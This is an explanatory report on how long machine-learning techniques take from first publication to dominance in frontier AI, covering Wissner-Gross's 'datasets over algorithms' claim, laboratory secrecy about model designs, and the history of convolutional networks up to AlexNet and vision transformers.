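# Lead times in machine learning: from a technique's first appearance to its dominance in frontier AI

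## What a lead time measures and why safety researchers care

In machine learning, a technique's lead time is the number of years between its first publication, or its first clear success, and the point at which most leading AI systems use it. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs get their abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all prominent AI systems are built with it, and they combine techniques of different ages.

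AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of their work concerns systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who starts a five-year project today has to guess how engineers will be building AI when it ends. She might guess well if the main techniques have already been published. But if they haven't, or if they were published among a few hundred other ideas that look just as good, she may spend five years studying the wrong kind of system.

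### Nearsightedness

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, imagined a person who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she chose the wrong part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord wrote that nobody could fault her for lacking omniscience, but they could fault her for exposing herself to bad luck when she could have waited. He called the underlying problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to address it. So, other things being equal, an hour of work against a threat is worth more the later it is done.

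Other things are not equal, and Ord gave several reasons for starting some kinds of work early, but he still thought it quite plausible that specific research done at once had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He was writing when the median respondent in a survey of 174 experts expected even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so "later" could mean decades. What his argument lacks is a scale. How blurred is a threat at five years, compared with twenty? Ord described the effects only qualitatively and suggested that quantitative models might bring big gains. For one part of the blur, namely how engineers will build the dangerous system, the history of machine learning offers something to count. (Only for that part. No publication date will tell anyone whether regulation would have done more good than engineering.)

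### Networks, training, architectures and objectives

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input, such as an encoded picture or sentence, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the incoming numbers using its own weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to the result and passes it on. The output might represent a label or the next word of a text.

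A network with random weights produces useless output. To train it, a program runs it on examples, scores the output, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved the score, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process many times. The optimizer is the rule that sets the size and direction of each adjustment. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, and people often use it as a rough measure of a project's size.

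A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each one computes, and which layers feed into which. Engineers normally settle it before training begins. The training objective is the score that training is meant to improve. An architecture can be paired with many objectives, and vice versa, so the two have separate histories.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, describes GPT-4, then the company's most capable language model, as a transformer, an architecture from 2017 that relates the parts of a text to each other through a mechanism called attention. OpenAI first trained the model on the objective of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a document. It then trained the same network on a different objective, producing outputs that people prefer, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

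In this report, a technique is any reusable method for building or training AI systems, such as an architecture, an objective or an optimizer. GPT-4's design has no single age because its techniques first appeared at different times. A technique's component age is its age when a model that uses it is released. The transformer's component age in GPT-4 was about six years.

### Where the clock starts and stops

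A technique's first appearance is the earliest publication that describes its working mechanism. Its first demonstration is the first published result in which it clearly beats the best alternative on a recognised task. Frontier models are the most capable models publicly known at the time, and a technique becomes dominant when more than half of the documented frontier models released in a year use it. Lead time is the time from either first appearance or first demonstration to dominance, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which starting point it uses.

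All of these definitions need judgement. Earlier papers usually contain part of any idea, so people can argue about which one first had the working mechanism. "Recognised task" is also hard to define. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, counts a benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare systems) as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. These criteria seem sensible, but a benchmark can collect its citations years after the result that matters, so a result may only qualify as a first demonstration in retrospect.

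An invented example shows how much a lead time depends on these choices. Suppose that in 1998 two mathematicians publish a method called braiding, in which neighbouring layers of a network exchange part of their output, and test it on a toy problem. In 2009 another group simplifies the method so that it runs well on ordinary hardware, and everyone later adopts this version. In 2014 a braided network outperforms every other system on a well-known speech benchmark. In 2016 one laboratory uses braiding in a frontier model. In 2018, for the first time, more than half of the documented frontier models use it.

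| The clock starts with | Years to the first frontier model (2016) | Years to a majority of frontier models (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| the original paper (1998) | 18 | 20 |
| the simplified version (2009) | 7 | 9 |
| the benchmark win (2014) | 2 | 4 |

All six numbers accurately describe the same history, so an essayist can quote 20 years to argue that the techniques of future AI have already been published, or 2 years to argue that breakthroughs arrive without warning. By the definitions above, braiding has a lead time of 20 years from first appearance and 4 years from first demonstration. A critic could still object that the 1998 paper described something else, which would cut the 20 years to 9. The 16-year gap between first appearance and first demonstration is also useful to know, because throughout that time anyone could read about braiding but no published result showed it to be better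 than the alternatives.

Real disagreements over dates are often milder. For *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI had to decide when deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, began. People commonly point to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Epoch AI argued that some earlier models already had the key features, and that 2010 fitted the evidence best. For something that took hold in 2014, moving the start from 2012 to 2010 doubles the lead time from two years to four.

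### Existing is not the same as being foreseeable

A long lead time shows only that the technique existed. Braiding existed in 1998, but that doesn't show whether a well-informed reader could have identified it then as the method most likely to succeed, or whether anyone did.

Suppose a safety researcher in 1998 has 200 methods to choose from, each with a paper and a toy result. If nothing distinguishes them, she has a 1 in 200 chance of working on the right one, and knowing that it is among the 200 hardly helps her. After the benchmark win in 2014, her chance might be one in five. She therefore has about four years of useful warning before the models of 2018, even though the paper appeared 20 years before them. A historian finds the 1998 paper by tracing the technique back from the 2018 models, which the researcher in 1998 could not do, and this method leaves out the techniques that came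 to nothing.

To show that an informed person could have picked out braiding, we need records from before it won that distinguish it from its rivals. These could show a benchmark win, steady improvement as researchers added data or computing power, or a theoretical argument that the competing methods couldn't match. The records need to be from that period because people who know the winner find the signs obvious.

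 Hindsight makes this kind of evidence hard to weigh fairly.

It is easier to check whether somebody did pick a technique out, because the evidence is dated public predictions specific enough to be wrong. But if enough people name a favourite, someone will name the winner by luck, so one correct prediction proves little without a count of the wrong ones. A lack of correct predictions is also weak evidence that nobody could have picked the winner, since it may only mean that nobody tried.

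Ord's argument depends on the foresight horizon, which is how many years ahead someone can name the techniques of future frontier models well enough to do useful work on them. The lead time from a technique's first appearance is a rough upper limit on this horizon. Nobody could have studied braiding in detail before 1998 without inventing it, so for work on braiding the horizon in 2018 was at most 20 years. It may have been much shorter, but the lead time alone doesn't show by how much.

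### What can date dominance

Dating a technique's first appearance requires old papers, while dating its dominance requires knowing what was inside the leading models of each year. The best source for the latter is the report a developer publishes with a model, provided it describes the design. Benchmark winners also help, particularly where a contest ran every year and the entrants wrote up their methods. They are good evidence for dating a first demonstration but weaker evidence for dating dominance, because the entrants in, say, an image recognition contest are a different group from the most capable models overall.

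Epoch AI's database of notable models, which held 3,545 models in June 2026, cannot be used to date the first appearance of an idea that began on paper. Epoch's staff mark a model as notable if, for example, it has over 5,000 citations, cost more than a million dollars to train (the threshold rises with the price of the most expensive model), has over a million monthly users or advanced the state of the art. But the database, reasonably, includes only models that somebody has trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, therefore qualifies, while a historically significant theoretical work on the same kind of system does not, because it reports no trained model.

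Coverage is also sparse for the early decades, with 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. Epoch AI took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, so these entries probably overrepresent methods that later turned out to matter.

According to its field guide, Epoch AI's database records training compute for 38% of models and parameter counts for 64%, but has no column for architecture or technique. Finding what share of frontier models used braiding therefore means opening the reports one at a time, though the database supplies a link for 99% of its entries. Epoch AI also defines the frontier in two ways. The field guide counts a model if it ranked in the top five by training compute at its release, while the overview page, *Data on AI Models* (2025), gives the top ten. Only 138 models in the database meet the top-five rule, so in a year with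 few such models, a single release could decide whether most of them used a technique. Training compute is also only a stand-in for capability, since a clever design can do more with less compute.

### Designs that laboratories keep to themselves

All this assumes that the reports contain the answer, and since 2023 many of them haven't. OpenAI named the transformer and RLHF in describing GPT-4 but declined to give further details of its architecture, size, hardware or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, to teach models to reason at length before answering, but it names no architecture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with long chapters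 on cybersecurity, alignment and the model's welfare. Its section on training covers data sources, the company's web crawler and the broad stages of training, but omits the architecture.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a transformer with a sparse mixture of experts, meaning a network split into many sub-networks, only a few of which process each piece of input. That is enough to count Gemini 3 Pro as using both techniques, but not to classify it more finely, because Google DeepMind gave no parameter count and attributed part of the model's improvement to architectural changes it did not explain.

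These companies are not outliers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers each year on 100 indicators of openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six of 13 companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Changes to the scoring may explain some of the fall, since the team rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. But Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also found that companies were withholding information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*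 (2026), the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fill part of the gap. A user can't run the network without knowing what it computes, so releasing the weights also reveals the architecture, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the training method. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open weights, and they scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues score detailed architecture, training stages and learning objectives as separate items. That separation is useful here because a historian can read the form of attention directly from an open-weight model but must rely on the developer's word for the optimizer.

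Because the definition of dominance counts only documented designs, the measured share can differ greatly from the true one. Suppose that a year has ten frontier models, that four have published designs, and that three of those four use braiding. The documented share is 75%, but the true share could be anything from 30%, if none of the six undisclosed models uses it, to 90%, if all of them do. Secrecy can also distort lead times. A lead time comes out too long when laboratories quietly adopt a published technique, because dominance seems to arrive later than it did. It comes out too short when a laboratory keeps an invention private and historians credit a rival's later paper with the first appearance. This hardly matters for something as broad as the transformer, which even fairly secretive developers have been willing to name. For a particular optimizer or variant of attention, the count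 rests largely on open-weight models, and closed ones may have adopted it earlier or used something else.

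## An early count: eighteen years from algorithm to breakthrough

Lead times were easier to count in 2016 than they are now, because the leading laboratories still published most of their designs. That year Edge, an online magazine that put one question a year to scientists and writers, asked for the most interesting recent scientific news. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, answered with a one-page essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). He picked six famous achievements in AI and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each were at the time. He used "algorithm" broadly, to mean a technique such as a kind of network or a way of searching through chess moves.

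| Achievement | Algorithm, with its implied date | Age | Dataset, with its implied date | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human-level" speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of words from a sequence of sounds, 1984 | 10 | Recordings of Wall Street Journal articles, 1991 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout, a method of searching possible moves, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
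| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 2010 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects in photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, 2010 | 4 |
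| Google DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, a set of over 50 games, 2013 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

Wissner-Gross rounded the averages to about eighteen years for algorithms and less than three for datasets, and concluded that breakthroughs followed datasets about six times faster than they followed algorithms. Without the rounding, the ratio is nearly seven. He argued that good algorithms often sit unused in the literature until somebody assembles a large, high-quality dataset, and engineers then adapt them to the hardware of the day. He thought the field neglected datasets because attention, funding and promotions went to people who worked on algorithms.

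If he was right, safety researchers have some time to prepare for the next breakthrough. The technique behind it has probably been in print for years, and the release of a big new dataset gives them two or three years' notice. Wissner-Gross also suggested that making AI friendly might be simpler if people worked on the friendliness of its data, because they wouldn't have to guess the algorithm.

### One productive decade

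Subtracting the ages from the dates shows that all six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992, while the achievements run from 1994 to 2015. Later achievements therefore almost inevitably have longer lags. The same table drawn up in 1997 would have had two rows and an average lag of 12 years. By 2005 the average would have been just under 14.

So the 18-year figure is the gap between a particular set of achievements and a particular decade of research. It might reflect an unusually good decade, or just that a technique from 1990 couldn't have had a 25-year lag before 2015. Either way, six cases with a rising trend are weak evidence that the next technique will take 18 years.

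### How different can a variant be?

Wissner-Gross wrote that five of the six systems used "a variant of" the old algorithm, so the starting dates for those lead times are open to dispute.

The translation row shows how much depends on this. In statistical machine translation, a program learns from pairs of translated texts to find the most probable English translation of a foreign sentence, instead of following grammar rules that linguists wrote. *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005), a tutorial that Google researcher Franz Och gave six weeks after the company's result, dates several later improvements. Early systems translated single words. In 1999 Och and two colleagues described a system that learned whole phrases, which preserves local word order and helps with ambiguous words. In 2003 he published a way to weight a system's components by directly maximising its score on an automatic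 measure of translation quality. The top-ranked systems of 2005 were phrase-based, and direct training on the score was standard in the best ones.

| Start date for the translation row | Lag | Average over all six rows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation (1988) | 17 years | 18.2 years |
| Translation by phrases (1999) | 6 years | 16.3 years |
| Direct training on the score (2003) | 2 years | 15.7 years |

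The 1999 date seems the most defensible, because the earliest publication describing how the winning systems worked would have to mention phrases. Changing this row alone moves the average by only about two years. But the other four "variant" rows are open to the same objection, and if all five lags shrank in the same proportion as this one, the average would be about 8 years.

### Achievements as finishing lines

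The end dates are also a problem because they mark publicised achievements. The lags therefore run roughly from a technique's first appearance to its first demonstration, well short of dominance. Some of the techniques never became dominant in frontier AI. Today's frontier models are not based on NegaScout, for example.

The first achievement in the table also didn't happen in 1994. Wissner-Gross described it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the Wall Street Journal recordings were of people reading sentences aloud. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected error rates for both kinds. When evaluators added car noise to Wall Street Journal sentences in 1994, human listeners got around 1% of the words wrong and a good machine made roughly ten times as many errors. On spontaneous telephone conversations, the machine got 43% of words wrong, compared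 with 4% for human transcribers.

A better candidate for the date is 2016. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that Microsoft's system made errors on 5.8% of words in telephone conversations between strangers, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. But IBM researchers commissioned their own human transcriptions for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and concluded that parity on those conversations was attainable but that nobody had achieved it yet.

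If we accept 2016 anyway, the convolutional networks that Microsoft's system relied on heavily were 27 years old by Wissner-Gross's own dating. Switchboard, the collection of conversations the field used as its test, dated from about 1992, so it was about 24 years old. With those figures, the average age of the algorithms rises to 21.0 years, and that of the datasets more than doubles, to 6.2. Microsoft also trained on newer recordings, but even those came from the early 2000s. As Xiong and colleagues remarked, the basic network structures had been familiar long before they came to dominate speech recognition. For much of that time researchers had both the structures and a lot of the data, so something else must have been missing.

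### Did the breakthroughs wait for data?

The 2005 translation contest is an unusually direct test because Google could compete both with and without extra data. The official results from NIST (2005), the American standards agency that ran the contest, cover two tracks. Teams could train only on text from a shared archive in one track, and on any publicly available text in the other. NIST scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

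| | Google, shared data | Google, unlimited data | Best rival, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 0.5131 | 0.5137 | 0.4657 |
| Chinese to English | 0.3531 | 0.3516 | 0.3073 |

Google won by nearly five points out of a hundred with text that its rivals could also have used. The additional text raised its Arabic score by less than a tenth of a point and slightly lowered its Chinese score. Och said that a difference of less than about one point on a typical test set isn't statistically significant, so the extra data made no practical difference. The essay's dataset is also hard to fit into the contest, because both tracks excluded text from after 1 December 2004, which rules out a collection gathered in 2005. In September 2005 Och described a model trained on 219 billion words from the web and listed more than a trillion words as a source of future progress, so the 1.8 trillion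 tokens probably belong to a later system.

Data still mattered. Och estimated that doubling the amount of translated text improved the Arabic score by 2.5 points, and that doubling the English news text added half a point. In a company blog post, *The machines do the translating* (2005), he also attributed Google's success to its computing infrastructure, which made it easy to run many experiments and handle huge datasets.

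Hardware is also a rival explanation in the other rows, since computers became much faster over the same decades. It looks like the better explanation for chess. Deep Blue used its 700,000 grandmaster games to favour openings that strong players had preferred, and once a game left familiar territory it depended on examining 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue already had the grandmaster games in 1996, when it lost to Kasparov.

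Breakthroughs would probably involve young datasets even if data were never the bottleneck, because the Wall Street Journal recordings, ImageNet and the Atari collection were tests as well as training material. Nobody can set a record on a test before it exists, and researchers tend to replace a test once programs do well on it, so records are usually set on fairly recent tests. The Atari collection also isn't really a dataset in the ordinary sense, since it is software that lets a program generate its own training data by playing old games.

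Wissner-Gross also dated the two columns differently. For Watson, he dated the algorithm from a distant ancestor in 1991 but the documents from their latest update, in 2010. If we date the documents from 2001, when Wikipedia began, they were ten years old when Watson won, and the average for datasets rises from 2.7 years to 4.2.

Finally, the table includes only successes. Because it leaves out large datasets that led to little, it can't show how often a new dataset leads to a breakthrough with an old algorithm. Someone would need to know that rate to treat a new dataset as a warning that a breakthrough is coming.

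### The predictions and a later version of the argument

Wissner-Gross wrote that the necessary algorithms and hardware might already exist for machines to write long creative works at a human level, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test "in a few years", given the right training data. In the Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person.

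The exams took about seven years. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The Turing test took about nine years. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a model at once, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. Long creative writing is hard to date because it has no agreed test, though language models can write at length.

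This was a good forecast of what AI would be able to do, if somewhat early, but it was less accurate about the methods. GPT-4's architecture, the transformer, came out the year after the essay, and OpenAI trained the model with far more computing power than anyone had used in 2016. Its training text was also much broader than collections of exams and conversations. A safety researcher who took the essay's advice and searched the existing literature would not have found GPT-4's architecture.

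The AI researcher Jack Morris defended an updated version of the data hypothesis in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). He matched each of four advances with a new source of data: deep networks with ImageNet, transformers with the text of the web, RLHF with people's judgements of good writing, and reasoning models with programs that check answers. He wrote that the underlying methods had arguably all existed by the 1990s. He traced the objective used to train language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind the last two advances to 1992.

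By that count, the first GPT, in 2018, combined an objective about 70 years old with a network design that was one year old. Researchers could have begun studying how a prediction objective affects a system decades before GPT, but they could not examine the inside of a transformer until 2017.

Morris would reply that the transformer was replaceable. He described researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward as it reads. On the same data, it eventually performed about as well as BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. This is decent evidence that the transformer wasn't the only possible route, although those researchers knew what score they were aiming for and that it was attainable. But the more interchangeable architectures are, the less we can infer from a new dataset about which one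 engineers will use, which makes the data hypothesis harder to use for planning safety work.

### Lags outside AI

Studies of other technologies count different intervals. Brian Potter used Claude to assess how much earlier a wide range of inventions could have appeared. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he found that most useful technologies arrive fairly soon after they become possible, with exceptions such as the stethoscope and general anaesthesia. Powered flight became feasible by the late 1880s, once there was a light and powerful engine, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Potter's interval runs from the last precondition to the invention, so it ends roughly where Wissner-Gross's interval for algorithms starts. It is more like Wissner-Gross's interval for datasets, if data were the last precondition. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New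 Technologies Diffuse?*, studied the period after invention. They estimated that 31 technologies took an average of 41 years to reach each of 139 countries, falling from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because a technology invented after 2000 hasn't had time to show a 40-year lag. Even the 15-year figure is a poor guide to how fast AI laboratories adopt each other's techniques, because adopting a new architecture mostly takes some code and another training run, not new infrastructure like the roads and petrol stations a country needs for cars.

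## Convolutional networks and AlexNet

A convolutional network is a neural network that searches every part of an image for the same small patterns. The design dates from 1980. For decades it had little influence on object recognition in photographs, then took over the field in about a year. The results of an annual contest show the change, so we can date this case more precisely than most.

### From pixels to a label

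A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness. In an ordinary neural network, each unit (one of the small sums that make up a layer) has a separate weight for every pixel. This requires a huge number of weights, and the network has to learn to detect a pen stroke in the top left corner separately from the same stroke in the middle.

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across an image. At each position, the program multiplies every pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over an evenly lit patch, the positive and negative terms cancel, giving 0. Over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and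 its outputs map their locations.

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a network called LeNet-5 that reads handwritten digits as follows:

1. Six filters, each 5 × 5, slide over an image of 32 × 32 pixels and produce six maps of 28 × 28 positions.
2. The next layer averages each 2 × 2 block of a map, shrinking it to 14 × 14. This discards exact positions, which vary with people's handwriting.
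3. Sixteen further maps combine the simple features into larger ones, and another layer of averaging shrinks them.
4. The last few layers combine the evidence from the whole image and score each of the ten digits.

For example, the end of a stroke in the upper left, a corner in the upper right and the end of a stroke at the bottom suggest a seven. Training sets the filters' weights, without anyone programming them to detect corners. It uses backpropagation, which works out the adjustments layer by layer, backwards from the output.

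Sharing weights across an image greatly reduces the number of parameters a convolutional network needs. LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, each with 25 weights and one bias, for a total of 156 parameters. If each of the layer's 4,704 units had its own weight for every input pixel, the layer would have about 4.8 million.

### Three possible starting dates

The layered design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. He published preliminary reports in 1979, then described the network in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). Layers that detect features alternate with layers that tolerate shifts in the features' position. The network learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of the cells that responded most to each pattern. After seeing the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, it could recognise shifted and distorted versions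 of them. With all ten digits, it worked only if he adjusted the settings carefully. He thought a larger network would cope, but his computer didn't have enough memory to run one.

Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Labs trained a convolutional network with backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate on digits from American zip codes, with the system declining to read about 9% of them. The group had 7,291 scans to train on, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*.

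By 1998 LeCun's convolutional networks had outperformed every other method in a comparison on a standard set of handwritten digits. A commercial system also used them to read millions of bank cheques.

The technique first appeared in 1980 if we count Fukushima's architecture alone, or in 1989 if we count the architecture trained by backpropagation. All the later convolutional networks discussed here used that combination, which eventually became dominant. The first demonstration came in 1998 at the latest, since reading digits was a recognised task with commercial value. Recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and success with digits did not persuade most vision researchers that the same approach would work there.

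### The 2012 contest

The ImageNet challenge began in 2010. Its organisers gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train on. A program could offer five labels for each test photograph, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each part of the picture, and trained only a fairly simple classifier on those features.

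Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered the convolutional network now known as AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version trained on additional images. The Xerox team that won in 2011 did slightly worse in 2012 than the year before, at 27.1%, so an easier test can't explain the gap.

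| Contest | Teams | Teams using deep convolutional networks | Lowest error with the supplied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | "vast majority" | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | "almost all" | 6.7% |

Russakovsky and colleagues gave no exact shares for 2013 and 2014, but the scores they listed show how quickly the field moved. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task in 2013, nine beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, and all but two beat the 2012 runner-up.

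If we treat a majority of contest entries as a stand-in for dominance, the lead times are as follows.

| The clock starts with | Years to AlexNet's win (2012) | Years to a majority of entries (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| the neocognitron (1980) | 32 | 33 |
| training by backpropagation (1989) | 23 | 24 |
| the comparison on digits (1998) | 14 | 15 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 0 | 1 |

Wissner-Gross's figure of 25 years for the same technique runs from 1989 to GoogLeNet, which won in 2014.

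Convolutional networks were slow to be adopted only for photographs, since banks had been using them throughout the 2000s. A safety researcher who wanted proof on photographs before studying them would have had a year before most competition entrants were using them. A researcher convinced by the earlier results on digits would have had fifteen years, but would have disagreed with most of the field for fourteen of them.

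### What an observer in 2005 could have extrapolated

Five years after the AlexNet paper first appeared, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) republished it, as *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a new prologue and epilogue. They wrote that the networks of the 1980s had lacked labelled data and, above all, computation. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that gamers bought to render video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at the same time, which suits a filter that repeats the same calculation across an image.

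Computing power was the easiest of these changes to foresee in 2005, because it had been growing for decades. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. If the size of the largest network that can be trained grows in proportion to computing power, a doubling every two years from 1998 would have allowed a network of AlexNet's size in about 2018, and a doubling every 18 months would have allowed one in 2013. Both dates are probably too early, because AlexNet also trained on far more images, and larger ones. An observer who extended the trend for ordinary processors would therefore have correctly predicted larger networks but expected the breakthrough too late. To predict the date more accurately, the observer would have had to notice GPUs, which a few researchers had begun trying out for neural networks in 2004.

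The data would have been harder to predict. Russakovsky and colleagues compared their 2010 contest, which had 1,461,406 images, to an established one that had 19,737 that year. The 74-fold jump happened because Fei-Fei Li's group decided to build ImageNet and found a way to pay online workers to label millions of pictures, not because of an existing trend. In 2005, people could see that the web was filling up with photographs, but they couldn't see that somebody would organise them into a test of this kind.

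AlexNet also used two refinements to training. The first was a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. In a small test, a network with such units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older, S-shaped kind. The second was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that the network can't rely on particular combinations of units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps but reduced how much of its training data the network memorised. The papers Krizhevsky and colleagues cited for these two ideas date from 2010 and 2012. An observer in 2005 might have expected training to improve, but couldn't have named these specific changes.

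But she could have read the general argument. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that cheap, fast computing, large databases and better learning methods were making hand-designed features less necessary. All three kept improving, so this was a good forecast, made well before the result. Few vision researchers accepted the argument. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the argument by the time they told this story, so they may have exaggerated their opponents' stubbornness. But only one team in six entered a deep network that year, which fits their account.

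### Did the hardware pick the winner?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. Convolutional networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had the idea in the 1980s, but their processors handled it badly. It was rescued when graphics chips turned out to be good at neural networks, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke". Fukushima's shortage of memory fits this account well.

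If Hooker is right, forecasters should follow chips as closely as papers. The effect may also strengthen over time, because chips specialised for today's methods make other methods more expensive to try. But *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that such a lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on whatever already runs well, as happened after AlexNet.

A writer for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, based a reply on the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The lesson is that the methods that win in the long run are those that improve most as computing power grows. On this view, deep learning won fairly because it delivered results on big machines and its rivals did not. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, agree about the mechanism but not about how welcome the result was. They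 argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it benefited more than other approaches from large datasets and faster computers.

Both sides accept that the technique needed much faster parallel hardware. They disagree about whether some other method would have won if engineers had built different chips. Hooker acknowledged that this is hard to model. A method that never got suitable hardware has no results to compare.

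Convolutional networks needed larger datasets as well as faster hardware. They were already the best method for recognising digits in 1998, on ordinary computers. Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes the related argument that the choice of tests helps decide which methods look best. Caltech 101, an earlier collection of photographs, typically provided 15 to 30 training images per category. A network with 60 million parameters would probably have memorised them and done badly on new pictures, even on faster hardware. So Hooker's argument explains part of the delay, but it gives less reason to think that convolutional networks were an arbitrary winner.

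### Seven years or more at the top

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reported that convolutional networks still dominated computer vision in October 2020, and showed that image recognition could do without them. The Google researchers cut each picture into square patches and fed the patches to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence.

A convolutional network is built to assume that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples. It scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but caught up when trained on about 300 million from a private Google collection. One vision transformer labelled 87.76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional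 network with the same training data, and needed about a fifteenth of the computation. The largest reached 88.55%, about the same as the best convolutional result of 88.5%, with about a fifth of the computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that the training schedule and optimizer also affect such comparisons, so the savings may not be due entirely to the architecture.

Hardware mattered here too. Other researchers had already replaced convolutions with specialised forms of attention, but these were hard to run efficiently on existing chips. Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed the standard transformer as little as possible so that they could use existing fast software for language models almost unchanged.

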